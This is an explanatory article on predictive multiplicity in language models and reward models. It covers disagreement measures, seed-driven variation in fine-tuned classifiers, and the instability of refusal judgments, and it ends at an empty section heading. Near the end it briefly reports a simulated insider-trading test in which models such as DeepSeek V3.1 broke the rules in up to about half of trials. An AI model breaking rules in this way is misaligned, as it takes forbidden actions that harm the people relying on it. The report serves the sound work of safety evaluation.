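# Predictive multiplicity in large language models and reward models

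## What predictive multiplicity is and how it is measured

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform about equally well on a task overall but give conflicting outputs for some of the same inputs. For example, two spam filters may each classify 95% of a test set correctly but disagree about one message. Their scores give no reason to prefer either filter, so an arbitrary choice between them determines whether the message reaches its reader.

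Statisticians knew about predictive multiplicity in small regression models long before large language models existed. It matters for language models because people use them to classify text, judge other models' answers and decide which requests to refuse. Researchers also compare two models' answers to infer each model's values, and for that they need to know how much the answers would differ if the models differed only by chance.

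### Training runs, seeds and reward models

A language model is a network with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the weights to better predict the next piece of text in an enormous corpus. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as labelling comments as toxic or harmless. Post-training is the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, and it includes training the model to refuse some requests.

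Every stage of training involves chance. A random number generator determines the initial weights, the order of the training examples and, if developers use dropout, which parts of the network to switch off at each step. The seed is the number that starts the generator. A training run is one complete execution of the procedure and produces one set of weights. A second run with the same data and settings but a new seed produces different weights. Fine-tuning runs usually start from the same pretrained weights, so the seed determines less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, classifies the seed as an arbitrary choice, meaning that developers learn its effect on the model only by training the model and examining the result.

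A reward model scores how good a response is. It learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Developers then adjust the assistant (the "policy") towards responses that score highly. Reward models produce scores rather than class labels, but two of them disagree about a pair when they rank its responses in opposite orders, so each pair can be treated as a question with two possible answers.

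### From rival explanations to conflicting predictions

*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) gave the effect its usual name, the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four people witness the same incident and tell a court very different stories about it. Breiman's main example is choosing the best five-variable regression equation from 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible sets of five, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

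He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. The experiment resembles the later work on seeds, on a smaller scale.

Breiman worried that if many equations fit the data equally well but each gives a different account of which variables matter, the analyst cannot tell which account is true. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) presents this as one of Breiman's key arguments against assuming a form for the process behind the data and then drawing conclusions from the fitted model.

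*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) shifted the focus from explanations to predictions. Two classifiers can weigh their variables quite differently, which is Breiman's problem, and still give every person the same prediction. The paper examined cases where equally accurate models give conflicting predictions, such as when one predicts that a defendant will reoffend and another predicts that the same defendant will not. It introduced the current definition of predictive multiplicity and the first two measures below.

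### The Rashomon set

"About equally well" needs a cut-off. Take a reference model h₀, a class H of models under consideration, and the error R(h), which is the share of items that model h gets wrong. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

S(h₀, ε) = { h in H : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε }.

If the reference model errs on 10% of items and the tolerance, ε, is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with an error rate of 11% or less, including any that beat the reference. Marx and colleagues call this the ε-level set, though "Rashomon set" is now the common term. A tolerance of zero would be too strict, since a model that is slightly worse on the available data may be slightly better on new data. Marx and colleagues advise making ε large enough that the set probably contains the model that will do best in deployment.

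The cut-off also separates multiplicity from two older ideas. Prediction uncertainty, as Ganesh and colleagues formalise it, includes every model the data leave plausible, weighted by its plausibility, while multiplicity includes only models good enough that someone might deploy them. Variance, in the bias-variance decomposition of error, describes how much a model would change if the training sample changed, whereas multiplicity can arise on one fixed sample.

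### Five measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of predictive multiplicity is the disagreement rate between two models, the share of items on which their outputs differ. Most other measures in the literature extend this rate to many models in different ways.

Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one model in the Rashomon set differs from the reference model:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

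Here n is the number of items, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs differ and 0 when they match. In a lending or sentencing application, ambiguity is the share of people whose result depends on the choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) also interprets ambiguity as the share of cases a system would decline if it gave no answer wherever a competing model's output conflicted with its own. The same paper adapts the measure to models that output probabilities by counting an item when a competing model changes its estimate by at least a chosen amount.

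Discrepancy takes the average and the maximum in the other order:

discrepancy = max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)].

Discrepancy is the largest share of outputs that could change if someone replaced the reference model with one other member of the set. It can never exceed ambiguity, because all the conflicts have to come from that one model.

*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* (Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) defines three more measures. One is arbitrariness, the share of items on which at least two models in the set disagree. Calculating it doesn't require a reference model. If the reference model is in the set, arbitrariness equals ambiguity, because when two models give different answers, at least one must differ from the reference. However, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella,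 Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) uses "ambiguity" to mean arbitrariness.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that disagree on an item. Its average over all items equals the rate at which two models disagree, averaged over all pairs in the set.

Prediction variance is the variance, across models, of the probability assigned to one class for one item. Unlike the label-based measures, it uses probabilities instead of final answers, so it can be lower when two models' answers conflict than when they agree. If two models give "yes" probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their answers conflict, but the variance is only 0.0001. If they give 0.95 and 0.55, both answer yes, but the variance is 0.04.

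### A worked example

Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same ten yes/no items. A is wrong on items 2 and 3, B on items 1 and 3, and C on items 4 and 5. All three are 80% accurate. Let A be the reference.

On a yes/no item, two models conflict exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. A and B conflict on items 1 and 2 but share the mistake on item 3, so their disagreement rate is 20%. A and C conflict on items 2, 3, 4 and 5, and B and C conflict on items 1, 3, 4 and 5, so each of these pairs has a disagreement rate of 40%.

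At least one other model disagrees with A on each of items 1 to 5, so ambiguity is 50%. C disagrees with A most often, on four items, so discrepancy is 40%. Mean pairwise disagreement is the average of 20%, 40% and 40%, which is 33.3%. The three measures give different figures for the same 30 answers, so a report that gave only one could make the models look much more or less alike, depending on which it gave.

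The number of models also matters. In the table below, the first row leaves out model C, and the last row adds a model D that makes exactly the same mistakes as A.

| Models compared | Ambiguity | Discrepancy | Mean pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A, B, C | 50% | 40% | 33.3% |
| A, B, C, D | 50% | 40% | 26.7% |

Adding model D lowers mean pairwise disagreement, but it cannot lower ambiguity or discrepancy. Once models disagree on an item, adding another model cannot remove that disagreement. Ganesh and colleagues therefore list ambiguity and discrepancy as monotonic in the set of models, and the standard deviation of scores as not monotonic.

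This makes ambiguity figures from studies of different sizes hard to compare. If models each have 10% error and make mistakes independently, five of them will conflict on about 41% of yes/no items. With 40 such models, the figure is above 98%, even though the models are equally accurate and any two still conflict on only 18% of items. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the figure grows more slowly with the number of models, but it still grows. A study with 5 models and one with 40 can be compared directly on mean pairwise disagreement, but comparing them on ambiguity or arbitrariness requires averaging the results over random groups of five drawn from the 40.

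The number of conflicts is guaranteed to grow only while the rule for including models in the set stays fixed. Apicella and colleagues measure the tolerance from the best model in their pool, so adding a better model can exclude others from the set and remove some conflicts.

### How accuracy limits disagreement

High accuracy leaves little room for conflict. Let two models have errors e₁ and e₂ on the same yes/no items, and let b be the share of items that both get wrong. They conflict where exactly one of them is wrong, so

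disagreement = e₁ + e₂ − 2b.

For two models at 90% accuracy, the disagreement rate depends on b. If they make the same mistakes, b is 10% and they never disagree. If their mistakes never coincide, b is 0 and they disagree on 20% of items, the maximum. If their mistakes are independent, b is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and they disagree on 18%, which is close to the maximum. An observed rate well below 18% is therefore a sign that the same items are hard for both models. However, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, stress that several models may agree on a prediction and all be wrong.

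Marx and colleagues state that discrepancy across a whole Rashomon set is at most 2R(h₀) + ε. This follows from the formula above, since no member's error exceeds R(h₀) + ε and b cannot fall below zero. Their paper includes an example that reaches the limit, with 100 points described by two yes/no features, 25 for each combination. A point is positive when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all four groups right, and the best ones misclassify one group. Four classifiers do this, each for a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50% of the points, twice their error of 25%, and all 100 points are contested.

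Ambiguity can therefore reach 100% even when discrepancy is capped at 50%. Requiring similar accuracy limits how many predictions any single competing model can change, but it does very little to limit how many a large set of models can change collectively.

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Their disagreement rate still cannot exceed e₁ + e₂, the sum of their error rates, because at least one model must be wrong whenever they disagree. For two models that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes, the expected disagreement rate rises from 18% with two possible answers to between 18% and 19% with more. The e₁ + e₂ limit applies only when a question has a correct answer, and many questions about values do not have one.

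The discrepancy among real classifiers may be far below the upper bound. Marx and colleagues tested linear classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of 5,380 defendants in which the task is to predict rearrest. Their baseline model had the lowest possible training error, 32.7%, and they set the tolerance at one percentage point. With these values, the formula allows a discrepancy of up to 66%. They then used integer programming, which can prove a solution optimal, to find the classifier within tolerance that agreed least with the baseline. That classifier's predictions differed from the baseline's for 17% of defendants. To measure ambiguity, they searched separately for the most accurate classifier that reversed each defendant's prediction. For 44% of defendants, that classifier was within tolerance. Across eight datasets of this kind, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%.

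Conflicts also cluster. In a companion dataset on violent reoffending, 72.9% of African-American defendants had contested predictions, against 37.2% of white defendants.

### Underspecification

The limit that accuracy places on disagreement between models applies only to the data used to measure accuracy. If two models each have 1% error on a validation set, they can disagree on at most 2% of it, but they may disagree more often on other kinds of inputs.

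In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same error on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. If all we know is that x + y = 10, then (3, 7) and (8, 2) are equally good solutions, but x − y is −4 for the first and 6 for the second. Validation scores likewise don't distinguish between these models, so a procedure that selects on those scores alone picks among them arbitrarily.

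Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which the training data lead models to rely on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped prediction on the training data, so we would expect every accurate run to rely on it. With underspecification, one run may rely on a sound feature and another on a spurious one, even though their scores are equal.

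To tell the two apart, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same system repeatedly, changing only choices, such as the random seed, that did not affect validation performance. They then ran stress tests on the resulting models to measure behaviour that ordinary validation misses, such as performance on particular subgroups, on data from a shifted source, or on matched inputs that differ in one controlled respect. The stress test results varied from run to run in every area they tried, including medical imaging and language processing. The systems date from 2020 and are small by current standards, but the reasoning does not depend on size. Because of underspecification, models from repeated training runs can disagree on unusual questions even when their benchmark results are indistinguishable.

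### The models that training reaches

Nobody can list the Rashomon set of a neural network. The exact search that worked for COMPAS dealt with linear classifiers on 18 features, and a network's weights form a continuous space with far too many dimensions. Researchers therefore train the network many times and keep the runs that fall within tolerance. Apicella and colleagues call the result the empirical Rashomon set, and they define it as the near-optimal models within a pool of trained ones. (Banerjee and colleagues use the same phrase for the complete set, with error measured on test data, so the term needs checking in each paper.)

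A sampled set of models can miss much of the multiplicity that an exact search finds. Marx and colleagues tried both methods on COMPAS. For the sampled set, which takes less computation, they fitted 1,100 logistic regressions that differed only in how strongly they penalised large coefficients. This set showed an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%, while the exact search gave 44% and 17%. They concluded that such a set can detect multiplicity but cannot rule it out.

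For a large network, however, the complete set would be close to useless for measuring multiplicity. A sufficiently flexible network could reverse its answer to any one test item and leave the rest unchanged, lowering its accuracy by at most one item. Unless the tolerance is smaller than that, for every item the complete set contains a model that gives a different answer, so ambiguity is always 100%. Ordinary training would never produce most of these models. The sample is the right set for studying what would have happened with another seed, because it contains models that training actually reaches.

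Every measurement of multiplicity depends on what the researchers varied. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 small networks on five standard datasets of tables and images. They varied the initial weights in one pool, the order of the data in another, the dropout pattern in a third, and all three in a fourth. New initial weights often made the models disagree more while leaving fewer of them within tolerance, so the size of an empirical Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members disagree.

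Estimates from a small number of runs can also be inaccurate. Apicella and colleagues tested how accurately smaller pools of runs estimated the share of the full pool that fell within tolerance. The typical estimate was off by 14 percentage points with 10 runs and by about 3 with 50. Training 50 copies of a two-layer network takes little compute, but one fine-tuning run of a language model can take hours and one pretraining run can take months, so many language-model studies use far fewer than 50 runs.

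## Repeated fine-tuning and classifications

Researchers can most directly see how much chance affects a language model's answers by fine-tuning one base model several times on the same labelled data, changing only the seed. For a classification task, they usually add a small layer that turns the base model's internal representation of a text into a label. The seed determines this layer's initial weights, while the rest of the model starts from its pretrained weights. Researchers then compare the fine-tuned models' labels on the same test items.

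*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that such comparisons are rare for large models, and uses three seeds for its own comparison. Much of the evidence from larger numbers of runs comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Initial weights and data order

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, separated two things that a seed controls. They fine-tuned BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model, using one seed for the initial values of the new layer's 2,048 weights and another for the data order. The four tasks were judging whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), whether one sentence implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a sentence from a film review is positive (SST). For each of the first three tasks, they ran every combination of 25 initialisations and 25 data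 orders. For SST, which has far more training data, they used 15 of each, for a total of 2,100 runs across the four tasks.

The table gives the standard deviation of the validation score, with each task's score multiplied by 100. The second and third rows are averages over the seeds held fixed.

| Runs compared | MRPC | RTE | CoLA | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 6.1 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 0.28 |
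| Same initial weights, different data orders | 5.8 | 6.6 | 9.0 | 0.28 |
| Same data order, different initial weights | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues concluded that the initial weights and the data order contribute about equally to the variation. In the table, fixing the initial weights removes at most about a fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) on any task, and fixing the data order removes at most about a quarter. Most of the variance must come from how the two interact, or from randomness that neither seed controlled.

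They also argued that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds for each task differed significantly in average score. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best and worst of 25 groups will usually look significantly different even if the groups differ only by chance. Only three of the eight p-values are small enough to be hard to explain this way. One initialisation ranked in the top three on all four tasks, which is more suggestive of a real difference.

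Much of the spread in scores on the three smaller tasks came from failed runs, which scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common label. Nobody would deploy those models, so they fall outside any sensible Rashomon set. On SST, where the runs trained reliably, the standard deviation was about a quarter of a point. The study compared only scores, so its results don't show how often two good models gave different answers to the same item.

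A later paper, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), varied the same two factors by training models with five initialisations and three data orders. Both factors affected accuracy on unfamiliar data to a similar degree but had no effect on accuracy on data like the training data, which is the pattern that underspecification predicts.

### Agreement beside accuracy

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) compared individual answers in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model of about 355 million parameters, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. The paper's "consistency" is the agreement rate averaged over the ten possible pairs of models, or one minus the mean disagreement rate. The figures it calls "variance" are standard deviations in percentage points,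 because the formula takes a square root.

The table shows six of the tasks, with figures from the paper's preprint. The last column gives the agreement expected if two models each had the mean accuracy and made mistakes independently. For accuracy p on a two-answer task, that is p² + (1 − p)².

| Task | Training examples | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Agreement | Agreement if errors were independent |
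|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 67,349 | 95.73% | 0.71 | 98.1% | 92% |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 85.05% | 0.24 | 94.78% | 75% |
| RTE (GLUE) | 2,490 | 84.04% | 0.47 | 92.78% | 73% |
| WiC | 5,428 | 68.4% | 2.83 | 79.09% | 57% |
| RTE (SuperGLUE) | 2,500 | 69.6% | 18.22 | 71.84% | 58% |
| COPA | 400 | 73.2% | 12.83 | 67.6% | 61% |

BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a passage, is the clearest case of predictive multiplicity. The five runs had nearly identical accuracy, yet two of them still conflicted on about 5% of questions. If their errors had been independent, they would have conflicted on about 25%. We can calculate from the agreement and accuracy figures that when one run got a question wrong, another run did too about 83% of the time, so most of the errors on BoolQ don't depend on the seed.

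In COPA, a model chooses which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect of a third. When one run got a question wrong, another run also got it wrong only about 40% of the time, compared with the 27% expected if their errors were independent. Two runs agreed about 7 percentage points more often than they would have with independent errors, but this gap is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions.

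COPA's 32% disagreement does not show the typical effect of the seed on equally good models, because the runs' accuracies had a standard deviation of nearly 13 points. Two models whose accuracies differ by 20 points, for example, must disagree on at least 20% of items. SuperGLUE's RTE has the same problem. Its standard deviation of recall (the share of positive items that a model labels positive) was 38 points, which suggests that at least one run almost never gave one of the two answers. The preprint's figures for RTE are also inconsistent with one another by about two points, so its agreement rate is approximate.

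The two RTE rows use the same entailment task and training sets of almost the same size, but agreement was about 93% in one and 72% in the other. Bui and colleagues used twice the learning rate for the SuperGLUE version, so each training step changed the weights more. They didn't test whether this caused the difference, but a less stable training recipe might produce far more disagreement on the same task, so a disagreement rate may not reflect the task alone.

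Agreement tended to be higher on tasks with more training data, but the correlation between agreement and the logarithm of training-set size was only 0.41, which could easily arise by chance with 13 tasks. There was no sign that any seed, including 42, which some practitioners favour, gave better results across all tasks.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples

Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned language models on few labelled examples, which constrain a model so little that we might expect the seed to matter a great deal. They converted rows of tables into sentences of the form "The age is 45" and trained the models to predict, for instance, whether a borrower is a good credit risk. They used Google's FLAN-T5 and T0, which the BigScience project released in versions of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Both models produce the label as text, and the fine-tuning methods trained only a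 small number of added weights.

For each dataset, they fine-tuned 40 models with different seeds on 64, 128 or 512 labelled examples, and set an error tolerance of 0.02, or two percentage points. Each cell in the table lists the figures for 64, 128 and 512 examples, in that order. Arbitrariness is the share of items on which at least two models disagree.

| Model | Dataset | Mean pairwise disagreement (%) | Arbitrariness (%) | Mean accuracy (%) |
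|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | Adult (income) | 5.1 / 3.4 / 4.5 | 14.0 / 8.8 / 12.0 | 74 / 78 / 79 |
| FLAN-T5 | German (credit) | 6.2 / 10.5 / 12.9 | 18.5 / 30.0 / 35.5 | 65 / 69 / 69 |
| FLAN-T5 | Diabetes | 6.2 / 4.8 / 7.4 | 15.6 / 11.7 / 21.4 | 68 / 59 / 70 |
| FLAN-T5 | Bank (marketing) | 4.7 / 6.6 / 6.2 | 12.9 / 18.0 / 17.2 | 67 / 66 / 79 |
| T0 | German (credit) | 6 / 6 / 7 | 18 / 17 / 23 | 71 / 71 / 72 |
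| T0 | Heart disease | 2 / 3 / 5 | 6 / 9 / 18 | 78 / 83 / 82 |
| T0 | Car evaluation | 6 / 5 / 2 | 19 / 16 / 8 | 81 / 86 / 94 |

The table omits the paper's T0 results for Adult and Diabetes because some of them are impossible. On Adult with 128 examples, the paper reports a pairwise disagreement of 8% and an arbitrariness of 10%. But at most 51% of the pairs among 40 models can conflict on an item (when the models split 20 to 20), so pairwise disagreement can be at most about half of arbitrariness. On Diabetes with 128 examples, discrepancy (17%) exceeds arbitrariness (13%), which is also impossible.

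In the remaining results, two models typically disagree on 2% to 13% of items. Adding examples doesn't reliably reduce this disagreement. On the car data, it fell from 6% to 2% as accuracy rose from 81% to 94%. But on the German credit data, FLAN-T5's disagreement doubled between 64 and 512 examples, while accuracy rose by only about four points. This may be because about 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good risks, so models that have learned little except to answer "good" will agree with one another. As they begin to tell applicants apart, they have more opportunities to differ.

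### Estimating consistency from one model

Training 40 models to find out which predictions depend on the seed takes a lot of compute, so Hamman and colleagues looked for a way to estimate this from a single model. The obvious candidate is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label. If a model assigns "good risk" a probability of 0.95, one might expect a retrained model to predict the same label.

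They found that this often fails, and an experiment on artificial two-dimensional data suggests why. They fine-tuned a language model on the data, mapped its answers, and found irregular patches of one answer inside regions where the model should have confidently given the other. Runs with different seeds had similar accuracy but had patches in different places, so a point may get a high probability from one run and fall inside another run's patch. A model's confidence at a single point does not show how much its output varies nearby.

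Their alternative, local stability, also uses the model's probabilities for similar inputs. The calculation has four steps:

1. Convert the input x into its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, and record f(x), the probability of the predicted label.
2. Sample k points close to x in the embedding space, all within a radius σ. The main experiments used k = 30.
3. Calculate the model's average probability for the same label across those points.
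4. Subtract the average absolute difference between f(x) and the probabilities at those points.

As a formula,

S(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/k) Σᵢ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)|.

Suppose a model gives an input a probability of 0.95 and gives its four neighbours 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.35. The neighbours average 0.65 and differ from 0.95 by 0.30 on average, so the input's stability is 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. Another input has a probability of 0.80, and its neighbours get 0.80, 0.82, 0.78 and 0.80, so its stability is 0.80 − 0.01 = 0.79. The second input is therefore safer by local stability, even though the model is more confident about the first.

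To test the measure, they used one model to rank test items by stability, then compared the ranking with the pairwise disagreement of the retrained models. With T0 and 128 examples, the absolute rank correlation was 0.96 on Adult, compared with 0.62 for confidence, and 0.91 on the car data, compared with 0.26. The values are absolute because high stability should go with low disagreement. In a timing test with 100 models, retraining and evaluation took about 551 minutes, while the stability method took about 24.

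In a few settings, however, confidence tracked disagreement better than local stability did. On the car data with 512 examples, where T0 was most accurate, the correlation with disagreement was 0.94 for confidence and 0.59 for stability. Confidence can therefore be informative, though unreliable, and local stability is not always a dependable replacement.

The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. Let f̄ be the "target" function, which the authors assume is the average of the fine-tuned models' outputs. The theorem states that, for a margin ε above some minimum,

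Pr( f̄(x) ≥ S(x) − ε ) ≥ 1 − exp(−kε²/32).

The average model's probability for the label is unlikely to be much lower than the stability score. The proof treats the neighbours as random samples and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. The bound becomes stronger with more neighbours.

The result follows mostly from the assumptions. Besides assuming that the fine-tuned models average out to f̄, the paper assumes that each one stays close to f̄ around x, in both output and slope, and that all these functions are smooth. The minimum margin depends on how close and how smooth they are, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute it directly. Assuming that every run stays near a common function comes close to assuming the consistency in question. The smoothness assumption also fits poorly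 with the irregular patches that motivated the measure.

With the sample size used (k = 30) and a margin of 0.3, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 8%. Raising that to 95% would take about 1,065 neighbours. Because f̄ is an average over runs, the theorem also doesn't directly limit what any particular retrained model will answer. The case for local stability therefore depends on the measured correlations.

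### When the labels are contested

Whether a comment is toxic is often a matter of opinion, whereas most items in the tasks so far have an answer that people would accept as correct. Toxicity classification is therefore closer to the questions researchers ask when they compare models' values. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model 40 times on 4,601 labelled statements from ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxic speech. They kept the 35 models whose training error was close enough to that of a published toxicity detector. They also fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter RoBERTa model 20 times on 100,000 comments from the Jigsaw dataset and kept 16 of the resulting models.

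They tested both groups on ToxiGen and three other datasets of hateful or toxic text. Among the 35 ToxiGen models, a pair of models conflicted on 8.3% of statements on average, and at least two of the 35 conflicted on 34.2%. For the 16 Jigsaw models, the figures were 6.9% and 23.9%. Putting the five discarded ToxiGen models back raised arbitrariness by no more than 1.5 points on any of the four datasets, so weak runs don't explain the ToxiGen result.

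Gomez and colleagues overstate the effect when they compare the 34% to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. If every model flipped a fair coin on the contested statements, two models would conflict on half of them, or 17% of all statements, twice the observed rate. They calculate that the average split on a contested statement is about 14% of models against 86%. A platform that retrained its detector once would change about one decision in twelve.

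To test whether the models conflicted only where people do, the researchers used two further datasets in which several annotators had labelled each text. They called a text clear if all its annotators agreed. The models conflicted more often on unclear texts, although their training had given them no information about how the annotators had split. But they also conflicted on clear ones. Disagreement between models is therefore a sign that people may disagree about a question, but not proof of it.

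The disagreement rate also varied by subject, which a single overall rate can obscure. Among the ToxiGen models, about 35% of statements attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of misogynist or misandrist statements.

Models can agree with each other and still differ from the human labels. On DynaHate, a dataset built to be hard for models, the published detector matched the labels only 58% of the time. Two of the retrained models disagreed with each other on only 8.4% of the same statements. If they were about as accurate there as the published detector, both would contradict the human label on about 38% of statements. Some of these may be mistakes, and others may arise because the models' training data reflects a different idea of what counts as hateful. Repeated fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two, because every run learns from the same labels.

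### The shared base model

Every run in this design also starts from the same pretrained weights. If the base model represents sarcasm badly, all its fine-tuned copies may misclassify the same sarcastic comment, and their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is robust. A second base model trained with the same recipe might have led to a different answer.

Let Y be the probability that a fine-tuned model gives to some label and B the base model it started from. The total variance of Y across training runs is

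Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | B)] + Var(E[Y | B]).

The first term is the variation between fine-tuning runs that share a base model, averaged over base models. The second is the variation between base models after averaging over their fine-tuning runs. Repeated fine-tuning of one base model measures the first term for that model only and gives no information about the second, which may be much larger. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) attributes about 90% of the variance in how well its fine-tuned models generalised to the pretraining seed.

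It is also unclear how well these rates apply to larger models. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that higher-capacity models conflicted less on medical tasks because they were more accurate. Larger models may therefore conflict less on other tasks with a correct answer, but this finding gives no reason to expect them to converge on contested questions.

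## Repeated fine-tuning, judgments and refusals

A classifier that always picks its most probable label gives a text the same label each time, but an assistant's replies to the same request can vary because there is usually some randomness in its choice of words. Researchers then usually use another language model, called the judge, to decide whether a reply counts as a refusal. Two fine-tuned assistants may therefore seem to disagree about a request because of this randomness or the judge's decisions, rather than any difference in their training.

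### Three sources of variation

Training randomness is the variation between runs of the same training procedure, which the previous section covered for classifiers. Sampling randomness is the variation between replies when one fixed model answers the same request repeatedly. The temperature setting controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one, and at temperature 0 it should never do so. Judge error occurs when the judge labels a reply wrongly or gives the same reply different labels on different occasions. Papers often use "seed" for both training and sampling randomness, so a paper about seeds may not involve retraining.

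Suppose that one training run refuses a request with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, and that each answers once, independently. They disagree with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). Two replies from the first run disagree with each other with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁), and likewise for the second. Rearranging gives

disagreement between runs = average disagreement within a run + (p₁ − p₂)².

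Only the last term comes from training. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, replies from the two runs conflict 34% of the time, but two replies from the same run conflict 30% of the time on average. A study that took one reply from each run would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole 34% to training, which adds only 4 percentage points.

If the judge labels every reply afresh, its random errors add to the disagreement within a run, so the subtraction removes them too. Systematic errors are harder to remove. For example, a judge that counts every cautious reply as a refusal raises both p₁ and p₂, and may raise one more than the other if the runs differ in tone.

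### Variation in one unchanged model

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured sampling randomness and judge error without retraining any models. Four assistants, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, each answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the 70,080 replies as refusals, partial answers or full compliance.

The flip rate in the table is the share of requests whose five replies did not all get the same label. Like arbitrariness, it grows with the number of replies. The last two columns give the chance that two replies to the same request get different labels, which is easier to compare with the disagreement rates in the previous section. These values are estimates based on the flip rate and Larsen's figures for how often the most common label occurred, and the true values could be up to about 1.5 points higher.

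| Model | Flip rate, temperature 0 | Flip rate, temperature 1 | Two replies differ, temperature 0 | Two replies differ, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 2.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 4.6% | 11.4% |

At temperature 1, then, an unchanged model can conflict with itself about as often as two retrained toxicity classifiers conflict with each other.

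Larsen thinks rounding is the likely cause of the flips at temperature 0, where the replies should be identical. Graphics chips can do the same sums in a slightly different order each time, and the tiny differences in the results sometimes change which word is most probable. Llama gave five identical replies to 73.4% of requests, compared with only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5.

Identical replies also test the judge, since only the judge can make their labels differ. Claude gave mixed labels for 1 of the 643 Llama requests with five identical replies, and for 9 of the 154 such Qwen 2.5 requests. The judge therefore caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. If it gave mixed labels at the same rate on the other requests, it could account for about 51 of the 81. Running the judge at temperature 1 probably made its labels less consistent.

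A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the assistants and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of about 35,000 replies. Both judges called most replies refusals, so they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two judges achieve, was 0.62. Llama counted 87% of the replies as refusals and Claude counted 80% of the same replies, a difference of nearly 7 points.

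Much of the instability came from switches between refusals and partial answers. Across all 20 replies to each request, the average flip rate was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

Judges can be much less consistent than this. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges with 4 to 27 billion parameters labelled about 280,000 replies from several kinds of tests, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them.

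Larsen's results cover only small models, but temperature can matter in large ones too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) ran a simulated insider-trading test 300 times per model at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of trials at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, while Qwen3 235B broke them in 1.7% at temperature 0 and about 30% at 0.7 and above. Two research teams testing the same weights at different temperatures could therefore get very different results.

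### Harmfulness after repeated fine-tuning

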